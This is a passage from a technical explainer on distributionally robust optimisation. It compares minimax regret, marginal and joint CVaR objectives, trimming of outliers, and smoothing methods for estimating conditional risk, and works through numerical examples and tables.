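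The correction also changes which of f and g is preferred. Suppose these are the only two predictors available and the four types are the groups. The lowest achievable error rates are then 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.90. The largest regret is 0.20 for f, on type C, and 0.05 for g, on types A and D. Minimax regret therefore selects g, whereas minimising the largest raw risk would select f. On type D, 90 percentage points of g's 95% error rate now count as unavoidable.

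Słowik and Bottou describe a more general version, which they call calibrated DRO. It subtracts a number, such as the lowest achievable risk, from each group's risk before taking the maximum. They prove that any solution of such a problem is a stationary point (a point where the slope is zero) of the average loss on some mixture of the groups. If the losses are convex, it is a minimum, so ordinary training on that mixture would find the same model. The mixture depends on the numbers subtracted, so choosing them is much the same as choosing how much each group should count.

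The correction has some experimental support. Oren and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort sentences into ten topics and minimised the CVaR over topics. From each topic's loss they subtracted an estimate of its entropy, the loss that even a perfect model of the topic would have. When 10% of the training text came from restaurant reviews and 90% from news, this method's perplexity on reviews (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 5.5 points lower than the 43 reached by ordinary training. Without the subtraction, training concentrated almost entirely on the news, which is harder to predict, and the model did worse on the reviews.

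The theory supports the same conclusion. Agarwal and Zhang consider a finite list of reweightings in which no example's weight exceeds B. If some predictor is nearly the best under all of them, their method finds a predictor that is also nearly the best under each, with an error of order B/√n for n examples. DRO's corresponding guarantee only bounds the risk under each reweighting by the worst-case risk, which may be mostly noise from one group.

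### What does the correction cost?

The learner has to find the lowest achievable risk on each group before subtracting it. Zhang and colleagues describe a direct method that trains a separate model on each group, measures each model's risk on fresh data, and then trains the joint model with these risks subtracted. This takes about three times as many samples as the last stage alone. The number of samples still grows at the same rate as for group DRO, and the learner can skip the measuring stage, so a few large groups require only a moderate number of extra samples.

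The correction is harder to estimate for small groups. A model trained on 50 people will probably be poor, so its risk will overestimate the lowest risk achievable for that group. Subtracting this estimate makes the group look better served than it is. Słowik and Bottou suggest adding data from the other groups, with a lower weight, when estimating the achievable risk for a small group.

Marginal DRO faces a further obstacle because the groups are hidden and each of the infinitely many permitted subpopulations has its own best model. If the adversary may reweight inputs and outcomes together, Agarwal and Zhang obtain a formula like the one for CVaR, with an additional search over rival predictors. They note that this formula does not carry over to covariate shift and leave that case to future work. Subtracting a noise estimate for each input would be simpler, but estimating that noise is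 about as hard as estimating the conditional risk.

Minimax regret can also make choices that look wrong. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three predictors and two groups. With a small gap of 0.01 filled in, the risks are as follows:

| Predictor | Risk in group 1 | Risk in group 2 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
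| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects the second predictor, whose risk is one point lower than the third's for group 1 but fifty points higher for group 2. It does so because it measures group 1's regret against the first predictor, which is perfect for group 1 but which nobody would deploy because it is useless for group 2. Minimising the largest risk selects the third predictor, which Agarwal and Zhang call "arguably the right choice".

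The correction also requires a judgement about what counts as unavoidable. If a clinic's records are poor because nobody invested in them, the model can't avoid the high risk for its patients, but the health service could. Subtracting that risk removes these patients from the hardest fraction and hides the reason they are badly served. Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend that, before any robust training, the developer find the best performance achievable for each group by itself and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, DRO can't help, because no joint model will do better for a group than the best model for that group alone. The developer should then look for the cause in the data or the model.

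## Why not train on the highest individual losses?

Marginal DRO averages losses over outcomes, then takes the hardest fraction. Joint DRO skips the first step and ranks individual examples by their losses. It minimises the average of the highest fraction α of these losses, so it needs neither group labels nor conditional risks.

The adversary in joint DRO may reweight pairs of inputs and outcomes, again with no weight above 1/α. The highest average loss it can reach is the CVaR of the individual losses ℓ:

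joint value = the minimum over η of [η + (1/α) E[max(ℓ − η, 0)]].

This value is never below the marginal value, because the joint adversary can match any choice the marginal adversary makes by giving each person the weight that the marginal adversary gives to that person's input. The weights still average 1 and stay within the 1/α limit, and the weighted average loss is the same.

The two formulas lead to the same conclusion and show where the gap comes from. The function max(ℓ − η, 0) is convex in the loss, so averaging the loss before applying it can only lower the result (this is Jensen's inequality):

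E[max(ℓ − η, 0) given X = x] ≥ max(r(x) − η, 0).

Suppose the threshold η is 5. If the loss at some input is 0 or 8 with equal probability, its conditional risk is 4, so the input adds 0 to the marginal formula and 1.5 to the joint one. If the loss is instead 6 or 10 with equal probability, the input adds 3 to both. The two formulas differ only when the loss at the same input can fall either above or below the threshold.

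### When are the two objectives equal?

The joint and marginal objectives can be equal even when Y is random given X, so Duchi and colleagues' claim that the joint objective is greater unless Y is a deterministic function of X is too strong. Suppose 20% of inputs are hard, with a loss of 8 or 12, and the rest are easy, with a loss of 0 or 2, where both losses are equally likely in each case. At α = 20% both objectives equal 10, because the highest fifth of the losses are exactly those on hard inputs. At α = 10% the joint objective averages only losses of 12, so it equals 12, while the marginal objective is still 10. At α = 50% the joint objective is 5.2 and the marginal objective is 4.6.

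The two values are equal exactly when the marginal formula has a best threshold that no input's loss can cross. Both formulas give the same number at such a threshold, so the joint value is at most the marginal value. It is also never lower, so the two are equal. Conversely, if the values are equal, take a best threshold for the joint formula. The marginal formula is at most the joint formula there, and at least its own minimum, which is the same number. The formulas therefore agree at that threshold, so it is also best for the marginal formula and no loss crosses it. If the noise has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, some losses will nearly always cross, and the joint value is then strictly higher.

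### Losses that are only right or wrong

The gap is at its worst for classification errors. Consider a deterministic classifier, one that always gives the same answer to the same input, and let e be its error rate. A share e of the individual losses are 1 and the rest are 0. If e is at least α, the hardest fraction consists entirely of errors. Otherwise it contains all the errors and some zeros. Therefore

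joint value = min(1, e/α).

Predictors f and g from the four-type example have overall error rates of 26.8% and 27.8%. With α = 20%, both score 1 under joint DRO. With α = 50%, they score 0.536 and 0.556, so joint DRO selects f, as ERM does. The score depends only on a predictor's overall error rate, so g can at best tie with f, however much better it performs on types B and C. Marginal DRO selects g at both values of α.

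The problem extends beyond CVaR. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a similar result for adversaries that can reweight the data within a fixed f-divergence. As long as the worst-case error is below 1, it ranks any two classifiers in the same order as the average error. A developer who tunes a model by its worst-case error will therefore choose the settings with the lowest average error.

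In practice, a learner trains on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, which does distinguish between classifiers with the same number of errors. But Hu and colleagues showed that with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, robust training on the usual substitutes has a solution that predicts the most probable class for every input, which is also what ordinary training aims for. For limited models with a single numerical output, any solution of the robust problem is a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which puts more emphasis on examples with high losses. For CVaR, the steeper loss is max(ℓ − η, 0). They concluded that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good because it is sensitive to outliers. They were more hopeful about regression, where training and testing can use the same loss.

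In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) derived the formula min(1, e/α) and showed that a randomised classifier can achieve a lower value. A single classifier with 90% accuracy has a joint value of 1 at α = 10%. Suppose instead that each prediction comes from one of five classifiers, chosen at random, which are each 90% accurate and never err on the same example. The average accuracy is still 90%, but no example's expected loss exceeds 0.2, so the joint value falls to 0.2. They also proved that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

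Their method builds such a set by repeatedly reweighting the examples towards those that the existing classifiers get wrong and training another classifier on the new weights. It then chooses the probabilities for the random draw. On four benchmark datasets, this gave better tail performance than training a single model. However, the improvement is in expected losses, and each person still gets one answer from one classifier, which will be wrong for some people.

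Randomising works for the same reason as marginal DRO, because both average losses before taking the tail, which turns 0s and 1s into fractions. Marginal DRO therefore has no advantage when there is nothing to average. Zhai and colleagues assume that each input has exactly one correct label, so every conditional risk is 0 or 1 for a deterministic classifier, and the marginal value over exact inputs is also min(1, e/α). To avoid this, the modeller must define subpopulations by a coarser set of attributes or assume, as Duchi and colleagues do, that similar inputs should get similar weights.

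### A regression with noise on one side

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regression with one input and one parameter. For 85% of the population, X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y = X + ε, where ε is standard normal noise. For the other 15%, X is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and Y is exactly −X. The predictor is a line through the origin, θX, and the loss is the absolute error. The best slope is 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority.

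Let U be a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1. For slopes above −1, the average losses are

left: 0.5(1 + θ)

right: E|(1 − θ)U + ε|.

The table gives these averages at several slopes, together with the marginal and joint values at α = 15%.

| Slope θ | Left average | Right average | Marginal value | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 2.09 |
| 0.38 (lowest marginal value) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
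| 0.63 (equal group averages) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
| 0.66 (ERM) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
| 0.73 (lowest joint value) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.89 |

These figures differ from the paper's description, which places the best uniform performance near a slope of 0, with similar losses on the two sides, and the ERM solution at a slope of 1. In these figures, the average loss on the right is nearly twice that on the left at a slope of 0. The two groups have equal average losses, about 0.82, at a slope near 0.63, and the ERM solution has a slope of about 0.66.

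The paper's main point still holds after the correction. Marginal DRO lowers the slope from 0.66 to 0.38, which reduces the minority's average loss from 0.83 to 0.69 and raises the majority's from 0.81 to 0.85. Joint DRO raises the slope slightly, so the minority does a little worse than under ERM.

This happens because the two adversaries select different points. At ERM's slope, the marginal adversary selects the hardest 15% of inputs, which are those below −0.50 or above 0.91, with about half of the weight on each side. The joint adversary selects everyone whose error exceeds 1.45. Only one in eight of these people is on the left, less than the minority's share of the population. Most of the others are on the right and happened to get a large ε. The learner responds by fitting the right side more closely, although no slope can remove the noise there.

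The joint value is also a loose upper bound on the average loss of groups defined by their inputs. At ERM's slope it is 1.87, but no such group that makes up at least 15% of the population has an average loss above 1.04.

A high enough noise level can affect the marginal adversary's choice, although Duchi and colleagues say it does not. If the noise were twice as large, every conditional risk on the right would be about 1.6, and almost the whole hardest fraction would lie there.

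### Mislabelled and unlucky examples

Real data contain wrong labels as well as bad luck, and both produce high losses. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network with ERM, with CVaR and with a related form of joint DRO based on the χ²-divergence. Both robust methods were less accurate than ERM, on average and in the worst of four groups defined by race and sex. Their accuracy also jumped up and down during training, even though the training loss fell steadily.

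The researchers then cleaned the training data by repeatedly training a model with ERM and removing the 200 examples with the highest losses, until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. On the remaining data, the robust methods became stable and performed well. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM got only slightly worse, while the robust methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

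Most of the removed fifth, which Zhai and colleagues call outliers, were probably people whose behaviour was hard to predict from their records, rather than faulty records as the term suggests, since ERM errs on about 31% of the people in the test set. If so, the experiment is at least as much evidence about random outcomes, which marginal DRO would average out, as about bad data.

Their remedy, called DORO, drops the share ε of examples with the highest losses from each training batch and applies DRO to the rest. Consider the ten losses from earlier: 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16. With α = 20%, their CVaR is 12. With ε = 10%, DORO drops the 16, and the worst fifth of the other nine averages about 6.2.

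The theory assumes that a share ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary source of outliers. If the losses on the clean data don't have very heavy tails, then minimising the trimmed CVaR comes close to the lowest possible CVaR on the clean data, and the remaining gap shrinks as ε does. No method can guarantee a gap of a smaller order. A second result bounds the risk of the worst group by the larger of two terms, three times the trimmed CVaR and

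(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ² limits the average squared loss. With α = 20% and ε = 1%, this term is about 1.5σ, so the guarantee is rather weak even with little contamination.

The experiments were more encouraging. The table shows accuracy in the worst group on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. The task is to recognise blond hair in CelebA, the celebrity photographs described earlier, and toxic online comments in CivilComments.

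| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Plain CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 12 points, but average accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. The worst-group gain shows that the negative theorems about classification do not determine what happens when a real network is trained with a smooth loss. On the other two datasets, plain CVaR did slightly worse than ERM. Trimming helped on all three, although its gain over ERM on COMPAS was tiny.

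These results depended on group labels in the validation data, which the researchers used to choose the final models. They tried several ways of choosing without labels and found none satisfactory.

Trimming can also remove the people the method is meant to protect. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, and some of the experiments trimmed 1%, so the learner could in principle have discarded the whole group. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), the first author's later doctoral thesis, concludes more broadly that heuristics such as reweighting samples usually do not work as expected when the data distribution changes.

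A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained sets of neural networks in which each network learns only from the highest losses in a batch. The fraction ranges from 50% for the strictest network to 100% for the last, which is ordinary training. Their method, CreDRO, treats disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty.

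Wang and colleagues tested whether wrong labels would mislead CreDRO by flipping 10% or 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They compared CreDRO with a version that selects examples at random. With 20% of labels wrong, the networks trained on high losses averaged 84.7% accuracy on clean test images, against 82.7% for random selection. The network with the strictest selection reached 85.4%, and the one trained on all the examples reached 83.8%. CreDRO was also better than random selection at recognising images unlike its training data. They suggest that mislabelled examples have erratic losses, while under-represented examples have consistently high ones, so the same mislabelled examples are unlikely to dominate the selection throughout training.

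This conflicts less with the COMPAS results than it seems to. When a fifth of the labels are wrong, a network that learns from half of each batch still trains on many correctly labeled examples, but with α = 20% the wrong labels could fill the entire hardest fraction. The class of a photograph is also much easier to predict than whether a person will reoffend, so fewer of the high losses are due to chance. The experiment measured overall accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images, so it gives no direct evidence about minority groups.

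### What favours individual losses?

Joint DRO's main practical advantage is that the learner can observe everything it needs. Each training example has a loss, and the learner can sort the losses to find the highest ones. Marginal DRO has to estimate conditional risks, which requires an assumption about how risk varies between similar inputs. If this assumption is wrong, the marginal estimate may be too low, and a group that the model serves badly may go unnoticed.

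Joint DRO also needs less data to approach its own optimum. Duchi and Namkoong studied adversaries limited by a family of divergences with a parameter k greater than 1, where a smaller k gives the adversary more freedom. With n examples, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the excess of the learned model's worst-case loss over the lowest possible one shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), where k* = k/(k − 1).

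For k = 2, the error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. For k = 1.5, halving it takes eight times as much. They proved that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Under further conditions, the learned parameters approximately follow a normal distribution in large samples, so a modeller can compute confidence intervals for them.

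The corresponding guarantee for marginal DRO gets much weaker as the number of input variables d grows. With p = 2 in the higher-moment version, Duchi and colleagues prove a convergence rate of n^(−1/(d+1)), so with ten variables, halving the error bound would take 2,048 times as much data. They regard this rate as conservative and saw faster convergence in simulations. The comparison also makes joint DRO look somewhat better than it is, because joint DRO converges quickly to the minimiser of a different objective. In the regression above, more data would only bring its slope closer to 0.73.

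The theory of CVaR now covers losses that are occasionally enormous, for which the variance may be infinite. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the average of ℓ^(1+λ) is finite, for some λ between 0 and 1. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to

(1/α) × n^(−λ/(1+λ)),

and no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. As λ approaches 1, the rate approaches 1/√n, and for λ = 0.5 it is n^(−1/3).

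Mulumudi and colleagues also propose an estimator for data that someone has partly corrupted. It splits the sample into blocks, caps the extreme losses, estimates the objective in each block and takes the median of the estimates. Its guarantee has the best possible dependence on the share of corrupted data, but the method is practical only for models with few parameters.

Some instability remains even with clean data. In one constructed example, one of two models has a strictly lower CVaR, but changing a single observation can reverse the learner's choice. The probability of drawing such a sample falls only slowly with the sample size n, roughly as n^(−λ). If the learner could estimate conditional risks well, using them would reduce this problem, because they average losses over outcomes and never have heavier tails than those losses.

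Finally, joint DRO protects groups that can't be identified from the recorded inputs. Suppose a lender doesn't record job security, and applicants with insecure jobs default more often than others with identical forms. Reweighting the forms can't reproduce this group, so the marginal value may understate its loss. The joint value bounds the average loss of every group that makes up at least α of the population, whatever defines it. Duchi and Namkoong intend their method to handle changes in such unobserved variables, among other changes.

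The bound is often far too conservative because the joint adversary can select people by their outcomes. It can form a group of only those applicants who defaulted after the model predicted repayment, even though nothing about them when they applied would have singled them out.

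## How can the objective be trained when each input has only one observed outcome?

A typical dataset records one outcome per person. A lender can see that an applicant defaulted, but not that 30% of people who submit identical applications default. Marginal DRO ranks inputs by conditional risk, which is the average loss over the possible outcomes for an input, so the learner has to estimate this average from data with only one outcome per input.

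Using each observed loss as the estimate of the conditional risk at its input does not work. If no two inputs are the same, this turns marginal DRO into joint DRO, and more data doesn't help. Suppose every loss is 0 or 1 and every input has a conditional risk of 0.5. No subpopulation is harder than any other, so the marginal value is 0.5 at every α. But about half of the observed losses are 1, so the highest 20% of them average 1, even in a sample of a million people. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, proved that in this example, for any α up to 50%, the estimated gap between the worst case and the average is at least 1/16 with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows, although the true gap is zero.

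### Several outcomes for the same input

The cleanest solution is to collect more outcomes. Where the labels come from human judgement, several annotators can label the same photograph or sentence. Duchi and colleagues analysed this design. The modeller draws n inputs, obtains m outcomes for each, averages the m losses at input i to get an estimate r̂_i, and uses these estimates in the CVaR formula:

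estimate = the minimum over η of [η + (1/α) × the average over i of max(r̂_i − η, 0)].

If losses lie between 0 and M, then for a fixed predictor the error of this estimate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

C × (M/α) × √((1 + log(1/δ)) / min(m, n)),

where C is a universal constant. The error has two sources. Sampling only n inputs contributes an error of order M/√n. Each r̂_i also misses the true conditional risk by something of order M/√m, and max(r̂_i − η, 0) can't be further off than r̂_i itself. The smaller of m and n therefore determines the bound. For 10,000 photographs with five labels each, it is no better than for five photographs with five labels each. With a fixed budget of N labels, the bound is lowest when √N inputs get √N labels each, and the error is then of order N^(−1/4).

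As with the groups of ten people earlier, too few outcomes per input make the estimate too high. In the example where every conditional risk is 0.5, the estimate at α = 20% is 1 with one outcome per input, about 0.72 with ten and about 0.57 with a hundred, even with unlimited inputs.

Nobody can rerun a loan or a prison sentence for the same person to observe a second outcome, so Duchi and colleagues treat this estimator as a gold standard that is seldom available for training.

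If the subpopulations are coarse, the data may already contain several observations from each one. In Londschien's setting, each environment, such as a hospital, has many observations, so the learner can compute the environment's average error directly. With a fixed number of environments, the estimated coefficients converge at the usual rate of 1/√n and are approximately normal in large samples if there is no tie at the edge of the hardest fraction.

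Small environments can still seem harder than they are. Londschien's method ranks environments by their squared average error, but estimating this square from n_e observations gives a value that is too high by σ²/n_e on average, where σ² is the variance of the errors. Suppose the environments are hospitals, σ² = 4, and the true average error is zero. The estimated square will average 0.4 in a hospital with ten patients and 0.004 in one with a thousand, so the small hospital may enter the hardest fraction only because it is small. Subtracting an estimate of the bias would correct this, but the objective would no longer be convex.

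### An adversary in place of the conditional risk

When repeats are unavailable, the learner can avoid estimating conditional risks one by one. They enter the dual formula only through the average of max(r(X) − η, 0), which Duchi and colleagues rewrite as

E[max(r(X) − η, 0)] = the maximum over h of E[h(X) × (ℓ − η)].

Here ℓ is the individual loss, and h can be any function of the input with values between 0 and 1. The right-hand side contains only losses, which the learner can observe.

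The two sides are equal because h depends only on the input. Averaging over outcomes therefore replaces ℓ with the conditional risk r(X), and the right-hand side becomes E[h(X) × (r(X) − η)]. The best h is 1 wherever r(X) is above η and 0 wherever it is below. Dividing this h by α gives the adversary's weights from the original problem.

With unlimited data this would be exact. But in a sample where all inputs differ, a function of the input can take a different value for each person. The adversary can then set h to 1 for exactly the people whose losses exceed η, so the objective becomes joint DRO again.

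The adversary therefore has to give similar weights to similar inputs. To raise the weight of one unlucky applicant, it must also raise the weights of applicants with nearly the same form, many of whom repaid. Their outcomes substitute for the missing repeated observations of the same input. This assumes that similar inputs have similar conditional risks, and the modeller has to decide what "similar" means. For example, measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes which applicants count as neighbours.

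### Choosing the weight functions

Duchi and colleagues compared three classes of weight functions:

| Class | Limits on h | Value with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Between 0 and 1, with a bounded kernel norm | Lower bound on the marginal value |
| Bounded Hölder | Between 0 and 1, changing by at most (L × distance)^(p−1) between two inputs | Lower bound |
| L^p Hölder | Same kind of smoothness, no upper limit of 1, but a limit on the average of h^q | Upper bound, if the conditional risk is smooth enough |

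In the kernel class, h is a combination of smooth bumps centred on the data points, and the norm measures how strongly h varies. The Hölder condition limits how much h can change over a given distance. When p = 2, h can change by at most L per unit of distance. As before, 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The first two classes give lower bounds because they only remove options from the adversary. A low value may just mean that the adversary couldn't isolate the group that the model serves badly. The bounded Hölder class with p = 2 does cover every permitted subpopulation whose weights Q(x)/P_X(x) change by at most L per unit of distance. This includes groups that blend gradually into the rest of the population, but not, for example, a group that begins sharply at age 65.

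The third class starts from the higher-moment objective, which is never below the marginal value. In the original objective, the adversary's best h jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a smooth function can only approximate it. In the higher-moment version, the best h is proportional to max(r(x) − η, 0)^(p−1). With p = 2, this is the excess of the conditional risk r(x) over the threshold η, which varies smoothly if r(x) does. With suitable limits, the class then contains the best h, so requiring smoothness does not change the objective's value.

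Duchi and colleagues ran simulations because theory did not show which class would work best in practice. They took the earlier regression with noise on one side and added input variables that have no effect on the outcome. They trained with α = 15%, the minority's share, and measured how far each model's marginal value exceeded the lowest possible value.

With 5,000 examples, the kernel method's performance degraded least as the number of input variables grew from 2 to 50, but both Hölder methods had lower losses overall. With a single input variable, both Hölder methods came very close to the optimal loss as the sample grew, while the kernel method stayed well above it. When Duchi and colleagues evaluated the same models on the worst 5% of the population, only the L^p Hölder method still did reasonably well, and they chose it for the rest of their work.

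This result is less surprising given that, with p = 2 and α = 15%, the higher-moment adversary can put all its weight on a group of just over 2%, so the method already trains for groups smaller than 5%. The comparison also uses only one family of simulated regressions. The result is a sensible reason for choosing a default, but weak evidence that the L^p class is best in general.

### Smoothing losses between neighbours

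The final method is easiest to follow for p = 2. For a given predictor and threshold, the adversary chooses a weight h_i ≥ 0 for each of the n examples to maximise the average of h_i × (ℓ_i − η). The average of h_i² can be at most 1, and every pair of examples must satisfy

h_i − h_j ≤ λ × (distance between X_i and X_j).

The number λ equals L/ε, where L limits how fast the conditional risk can change with the input and ε is a small positive number that comes from the proof. Duchi and colleagues tune λ as a single setting.

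As with CVaR, we can replace this maximisation by a minimisation. Attach a variable B_ij ≥ 0 to each pair's constraint, as a price for giving example i more weight than example j. The adversary's best value then equals the minimum over all B of

√( average over i of max(ℓ_i − s_i − η, 0)² ) + (λ/n²) × the sum over all pairs of [distance × B_ij],

where s_i = (1/n) × the sum over j of (B_ij − B_ji).

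The variables B_ij form a transport plan. Raising B_ij moves some of the loss of example i to example j without changing the total loss, and s_i is the net amount that leaves example i. The second term penalizes each movement in proportion to its distance, so moving loss to a close neighbour adds only a small penalty. *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, an earlier version of the paper by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, describes this as smoothing the losses over nearby observations and giving more weight to those whose smoothed risk is high.

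The learner divides the whole expression by α, adds η, and minimises the result over θ, η and B together. (In the version with guarantees, the expression can't fall below ε.) The problem is still convex if the loss is convex in θ.

Suppose applicants A and B are nearly identical, at a distance of 0.1, and have losses of 8 and 0 respectively. Applicant C is about 2 away from both and has a loss of 6. Let η = 3 and λ = 1.

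Without smoothing, A exceeds the threshold by 5 and C by 3, so the expression equals √((25 + 0 + 9)/3) = 3.37. Moving 4 units of loss from A to B changes the three losses to 4, 4 and 6. The excesses are now 1, 1 and 3, and the square root falls to 1.91. The penalty for the move is λ × 0.1 × 4/3 = 0.13, which brings the total to about 2.05. The best plan moves about 3.9 units from A to B and none from C, because the penalty for moving C's loss so far would be larger than the reduction in the square root.

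The adversary's weights are proportional to the remaining excesses. Before smoothing, A had 62.5% of the weight and C had 37.5%. After smoothing, A has about 22%, B has 18% and C has 60%. A's high loss now looks like bad luck, because someone with almost the same form had no loss.

The result depends on λ:

| λ | Losses of A, B and C after smoothing | Value of the expression | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
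| 0 | 4.67, 4.67, 4.67 | 1.67 | 33% |
| 1 | 4.10, 3.90, 6 | 2.05 | 60% |
| 15 or more | 8, 0, 6 | 3.37 | 37.5% |

If the true conditional risk is 4 for A and B and 6 for C, the correct value is 1.91. The result is close to this when λ = 1, too low when λ = 0, and much too high when λ is large.

The first and last rows show two general limits. When L = 0, and so λ = 0, moving loss adds no penalty, and the learner can level all the losses to their average. The expression becomes max(average loss − η, 0), and the best threshold is the average loss, so the objective is the same as in ERM. As L goes to infinity, the penalty becomes too large for any movement to reduce the objective, so every B_ij is zero and the objective becomes the higher-moment version of joint DRO. Setting every B_ij to zero is always allowed, so the smoothed objective never exceeds that version of joint DRO.

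The choice of L therefore also determines where the method falls between ordinary training and joint DRO. Duchi and colleagues choose L on held-out data, using repeated outcomes for the same input where they have them. Without repeats, the choice is harder because held-out data show only one loss per input. In one simulation, marginal DRO did better than joint DRO over several orders of magnitude of L/ε.

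Smoothing can't help an example that has no neighbours. If C's loss of 6 was bad luck, we couldn't tell from these three records. Smoothing causes the opposite mistake when the conditional risk changes abruptly. If B had a genetic variant that made the model much more accurate for B but barely changed B's distance from A, smoothing would hide part of A's true risk.

The method is also computationally demanding, because it uses a variable B_ij for every ordered pair of examples. With 1,000 examples there are a million variables, and with 10,000 there are 100 million. The 162,770 celebrity photographs mentioned earlier would require about 26 billion, which would take more than 100 gigabytes at four bytes each. Keeping only the pairs that are close together would reduce this number, and the approximation would be cautious because removing options from a minimisation cannot lower its value.

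### How much data does the method need?

The slow convergence rate mentioned earlier comes from a guarantee that Duchi and colleagues prove for the predictor that minimises this objective. They assume that losses are bounded, that inputs and outcomes lie in a bounded region, and that neither the loss nor the conditional risk changes by more than L per unit of distance. With d input variables, at least two of them, and p between 1 and 2, the predictor's marginal value is with high probability at most

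the lowest possible higher-moment value + ε^(q−1)/α + (K/α) × n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)).

The factor K does not depend on the sample size, but it grows as ε shrinks, roughly like 1/ε² when p = 2. The middle term does not shrink with more data if ε stays fixed. Lowering ε to reduce the middle term therefore makes the last term larger.

The last term shrinks slowly because neighbours are far apart when there are many input variables. If we spread 1,000 points evenly over a line of length 1, adjacent points are 0.001 apart, but in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, they are about 0.5 apart. An applicant's nearest neighbour may then be a very different person, in which case the average of their losses is a poor estimate of either one's expected loss.

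The next table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the last term:

| Input variables | p = 2 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 2,048 | about 4.2 million |

With p = 2 and ten input variables, a modeller who has 5,000 examples would need about ten million to halve the last term. At the usual 1/√n rate, halving it would take four times as many examples, whatever the number of variables.

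The table seems to favour p = 2, but p also determines the training target. As p approaches 1, the higher-moment value approaches the marginal value, so the target becomes more accurate but harder to estimate. For predictor f from the four-type example, with α = 0.2, the marginal value is 0.54, and the higher-moment value is about 0.62 at p = 1.5 and 0.72 at p = 2. In simulations with 1, 10 and 50 input variables, Duchi and colleagues found that p = 2 worked best and that results generally got worse as p approached 1. The easier estimation at p = 2 seems to have outweighed the less accurate target.

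The second result is more favourable but bounds the error in only one direction. The training objective can fall below the true higher-moment value by at most an amount that shrinks like n^(−1/4), plus a floor that depends on ε. Halving the shrinking part takes 16 times as much data, regardless of the number of input variables.

If the conditional risk is smooth, the adversary's best weight function for the whole population is also available in the sample, after a small adjustment. The sample value is therefore at least about as high as the value of that function, and the average of a single fixed function converges quickly in any number of dimensions. Showing that the sample value isn't much too high is harder, because the proof must show that no other smooth function raises it much by fitting the noise, and there are far more smooth functions in high dimensions.

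The objective is therefore more likely to overestimate the worst-case risk than to underestimate it, which is the safer error. But if L is too small to allow for how fast the true conditional risk changes, the adversary cannot use its best weight function and the argument fails. Overestimating the risk can also lead the learner to choose a worse predictor.

Duchi and colleagues conjecture that the one-sided result explains why their method does better in practice than the slow rate would imply. In simulations, they trained with α = 30% and measured the loss on the worst 5% of the population. With up to ten input variables, marginal DRO was substantially better than ERM and joint DRO with as few as 500 examples. With 50 variables it converged more slowly, but still beat both once the sample exceeded 1,000. The researchers chose the smoothness setting using 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 repeated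 outcomes each, an advantage few real projects would have.

### Simple groups and ordered shifts

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) restricts the adversary by limiting how complicated the weight function can be, instead of requiring it to be smooth. It argues that the kernel and Hölder restrictions still let the adversary single out mislabelled examples and hard majority examples. This is plausible when there are many input variables, because the data points are then far apart, and even a smooth function can give a high weight to one point and a low weight to the next.

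The adversary begins with a prior distribution over weight functions, fixed before seeing the data. It can move away from this prior by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most γ. The divergence corresponds to the number of extra bits needed to describe the adversary's choice. Describing a group of photographs that share a background takes far fewer bits than listing randomly mislabelled photographs, which have nothing else in common.

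For losses between 0 and M and a predictor with k parameters, the estimation error is roughly of order

(M/α) × √((γ + k log n)/n).

This is close to the usual 1/√n rate, and its exponent does not depend on the number of input variables. The faster rate applies to a narrower aim, good performance on groups that the simple weight functions can describe. The bound also gives little information about a neural network with more parameters than training examples.

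In practice the adversary is a small neural network or a linear layer. It trains alternately with the predictor, raising the weights of examples with losses above the threshold and lowering the others. This needs no variables for pairs of examples, so it suits larger datasets, but the problem is no longer convex and training may settle on a poor solution. The adversary also takes each example's label as input, so it can change the mix of outcomes as well as inputs. The method therefore falls between marginal and joint DRO, and it limits the adversary by keeping it simple instead of by averaging over outcomes.

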